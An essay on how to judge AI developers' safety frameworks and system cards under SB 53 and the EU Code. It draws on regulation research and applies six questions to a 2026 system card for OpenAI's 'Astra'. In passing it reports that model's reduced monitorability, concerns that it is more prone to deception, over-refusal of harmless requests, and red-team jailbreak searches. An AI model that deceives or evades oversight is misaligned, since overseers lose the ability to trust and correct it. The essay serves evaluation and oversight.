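A separate compliance document lets the developer keep its voluntary policy outside the law, so the safety team can write down what it really plans to do. If every sentence of the voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones. However, this separation also makes the detailed promises about safeguards the hardest for the state to enforce.

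### Evidence from fields with longer records

Governments have required companies in many other industries to plan for risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, compares such requirements with rules that prescribe a technology or a result. It argues that planning requirements make sense when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and when officials cannot easily measure results. Both conditions hold for misuse safeguards, so the basic approach of SB 53 and the Code is reasonable.

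Planning requirements have sometimes worked. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear's study of about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, found that releases of toxic chemicals fell further at plants in states that required them to plan how to reduce pollution. Outsiders could see whether the plans were working because the plants also had to report the weight of chemicals they released each year, but nobody publishes a comparable yearly figure for jailbreaks.

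Employment law shows how courts can mistake documented process for results when the law is vague and outcomes are hard to judge. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) found that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating special offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law whether or not hiring changed. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. A jury could likewise treat a long safety framework as evidence that an AI developer took care, without asking whether the safeguards work.

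Safety documents can also reassure the people who write them. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show that it was safe to fly. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fatal fire risk. BAE Systems, which prepared the Nimrod's safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence's project team still accepted the work. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the exercise as a formality.

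An AI developer may be in a similar position when it writes a Model Report for a product it already intends to sell. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short and written by people who knew the aircraft, so that somebody would use them.

Computer security is the closest comparison because it also involves attackers who adapt. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, intruders began stealing the details of some 40 million cards. This single case cannot show how often certified companies are breached. A larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017) by Corey Angst and colleagues, covers more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more at hospitals that seemed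 to have made security part of their daily work than at those that seemed to have adopted it for show. Angst and colleagues inferred which group each hospital belonged to from characteristics such as size and age, so the result is only suggestive.

Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) that healthcare organisations that invested in security before suffering a breach had fewer failures afterwards, but that the benefit was smaller when the government had required the investment. If the same is true of AI developers, a classifier built to satisfy a regulator may protect people less than one built because the company fears an attack.

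Other research suggests how to make written commitments more effective. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), a study of 708 American workplaces by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, found that employers that made particular people responsible for diversity made more progress than those that relied on training or on evaluating managers. Karnofsky similarly says that Anthropic's scaling policy worked partly because it put a senior official in charge. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that factories covered by the US Clean Air Act were more likely to keep promises to police themselves if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. For AI, the equivalent of an inspection would be an official attack test, and regulators have announced very few.

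### What outsiders can do with documents

Some of the best evidence against developers comes from their own documents. The Midas Project noticed the missing tiers because OpenAI had published its framework, and it could criticise xAI's coding model because xAI had published both the limit and the score. After the Hugging Face hack, experts compared OpenAI's models with its written policy and argued that the models might have crossed a threshold that was supposed to make the company pause development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*). An employee who wants to report a problem can also point to a broken promise much more easily than prove that a safeguard is weak.

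Publication can also lead a company to correct itself. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI added that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Later that month it corrected health scores that a faulty test setup had distorted. But disclosure can also expose a company to criticism that a less open one might have avoided. OpenAI had disclosed in the card that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressing alarm at reports that the model was less auditable and more prone to deception.

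Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and governments check their claims. The checking is less developed, and they say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that not prescribing standards is a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for legislators. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but proposes that an expert board could write them. The accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies are already written this way, by a board under the supervision of a federal regulator rather than by the companies themselves.

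A duty to match the "state of the art" could also raise the standard without new legislation. METR (2025) quotes the Code's definition of the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". If one developer started measuring how much computing power an automated attacker needs to find a jailbreak, the AI Office could ask every other signatory why its report contains no such figure. FAR.AI found that other developers already use defences against every weakness it identified in Gemini and Grok, which would help the Office make its case.

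The Code is stricter about documents than about safeguards, however, because a signatory's framework has to be state of the art but its safeguards only have to be "appropriate". The standard also rises only if leading developers reveal what they do, and a company that publishes its best methods helps the regulator demand more from everyone, including itself.

### Six questions for a framework or system card

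A reader can learn a lot about a safeguard by looking for the details others would need to judge an attack on it.

| Question | Evidence of resistance | Evidence of process only |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A stated level of skill, access and money | "Malicious actors" |
| How hard did the testers try? | Hours, attempts or cost, with the number of jailbreaks found | "Extensive red-teaming" |
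| What result would have counted as failure? | A limit set before testing | Safeguards judged "sufficient" afterwards |
| Who tested the safeguards? | Named outsiders whose access the developer describes | Staff only, or experts who "may" take part |
| What did they attack? | The complete system that customers use | The model alone, or an earlier version |
| What happened because of the results? | A delayed release, restricted access, or a repair and a new test | No decision that depended on the results |

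The questions about failure and consequences deserve the most weight. Any company can describe a thorough test, so the length of the description means very little. But a company that sets a limit in advance risks an embarrassing result, and delaying a release can cost it millions of dollars a day.

A missing answer may mean only that the developer left it out of the public version, and an official can ask for the full version. But developers have little reason to hide how many hours the testers worked, because that number doesn't help attackers.

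### The questions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra, published on 3 September 2026, is a good test because it is far more detailed than the framework OpenAI wrote for the law. OpenAI describes the attackers it has in mind fairly clearly. In biology, the attacker is mainly a novice who repeatedly probes the model for help with a known pathogen. For cyber, OpenAI considered both well-resourced groups and smaller operations, and three scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It showed its detailed biological scenarios only to trusted outsiders. It does not specify how much time or money any attacker has.

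The card reports that part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of AI chip, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost $300,000, about 20 times the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated as a minimum for breaking GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacking software could also see Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which made its task easier than a real attacker's. The search found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, but OpenAI does not report how many, so the effort per jailbreak is unknown. The average would be 100,000 hours if the search found 2 and 1,000 hours if it found 200. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place for the ones it found.

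In the card's sections on jailbreaks and misuse, OpenAI set no failure limit for the safeguards. It describes how it rates a jailbreak's severity, but not how severe or how easy to find a jailbreak would have to be to stop the release. OpenAI did set limits for dangerous knowledge. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, a score above 31% counted as a warning sign, and Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after reading an unpublished internal report.

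Four private companies also attacked the safeguards with more access than ordinary users have, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The card does not name the companies or say how many hours they spent, so this result is hard to interpret. The tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, are more informative. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore gave some answer to about one in six, though how dangerous those answers are may vary a lot. It also failed to allow 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI published these figures even though they show weaknesses in its safeguards, which suggests that it wanted to do more than look good.

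The card's most impressive percentages come from a test of the model without the classifiers that protect customers' versions, so they measure only one layer of the system. Astra resisted 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. OpenAI explains that attacking software had written these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

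Test results did affect the release. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. A developer that cared only about its documents would hardly have accepted that delay. However, the result that prompted the delay measured Astra's capabilities, and some of the pauses in training followed the Hugging Face hack. These events do not show that OpenAI would hold back a model because its safeguards had failed a test.

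The card is therefore good evidence that OpenAI attacked its safeguards seriously and repaired weaknesses it found, but it does not show how difficult a successful attack would now be. The most useful addition would be the number of jailbreaks found in those 200,000 hours, followed by the result of repeating the search after the repairs.
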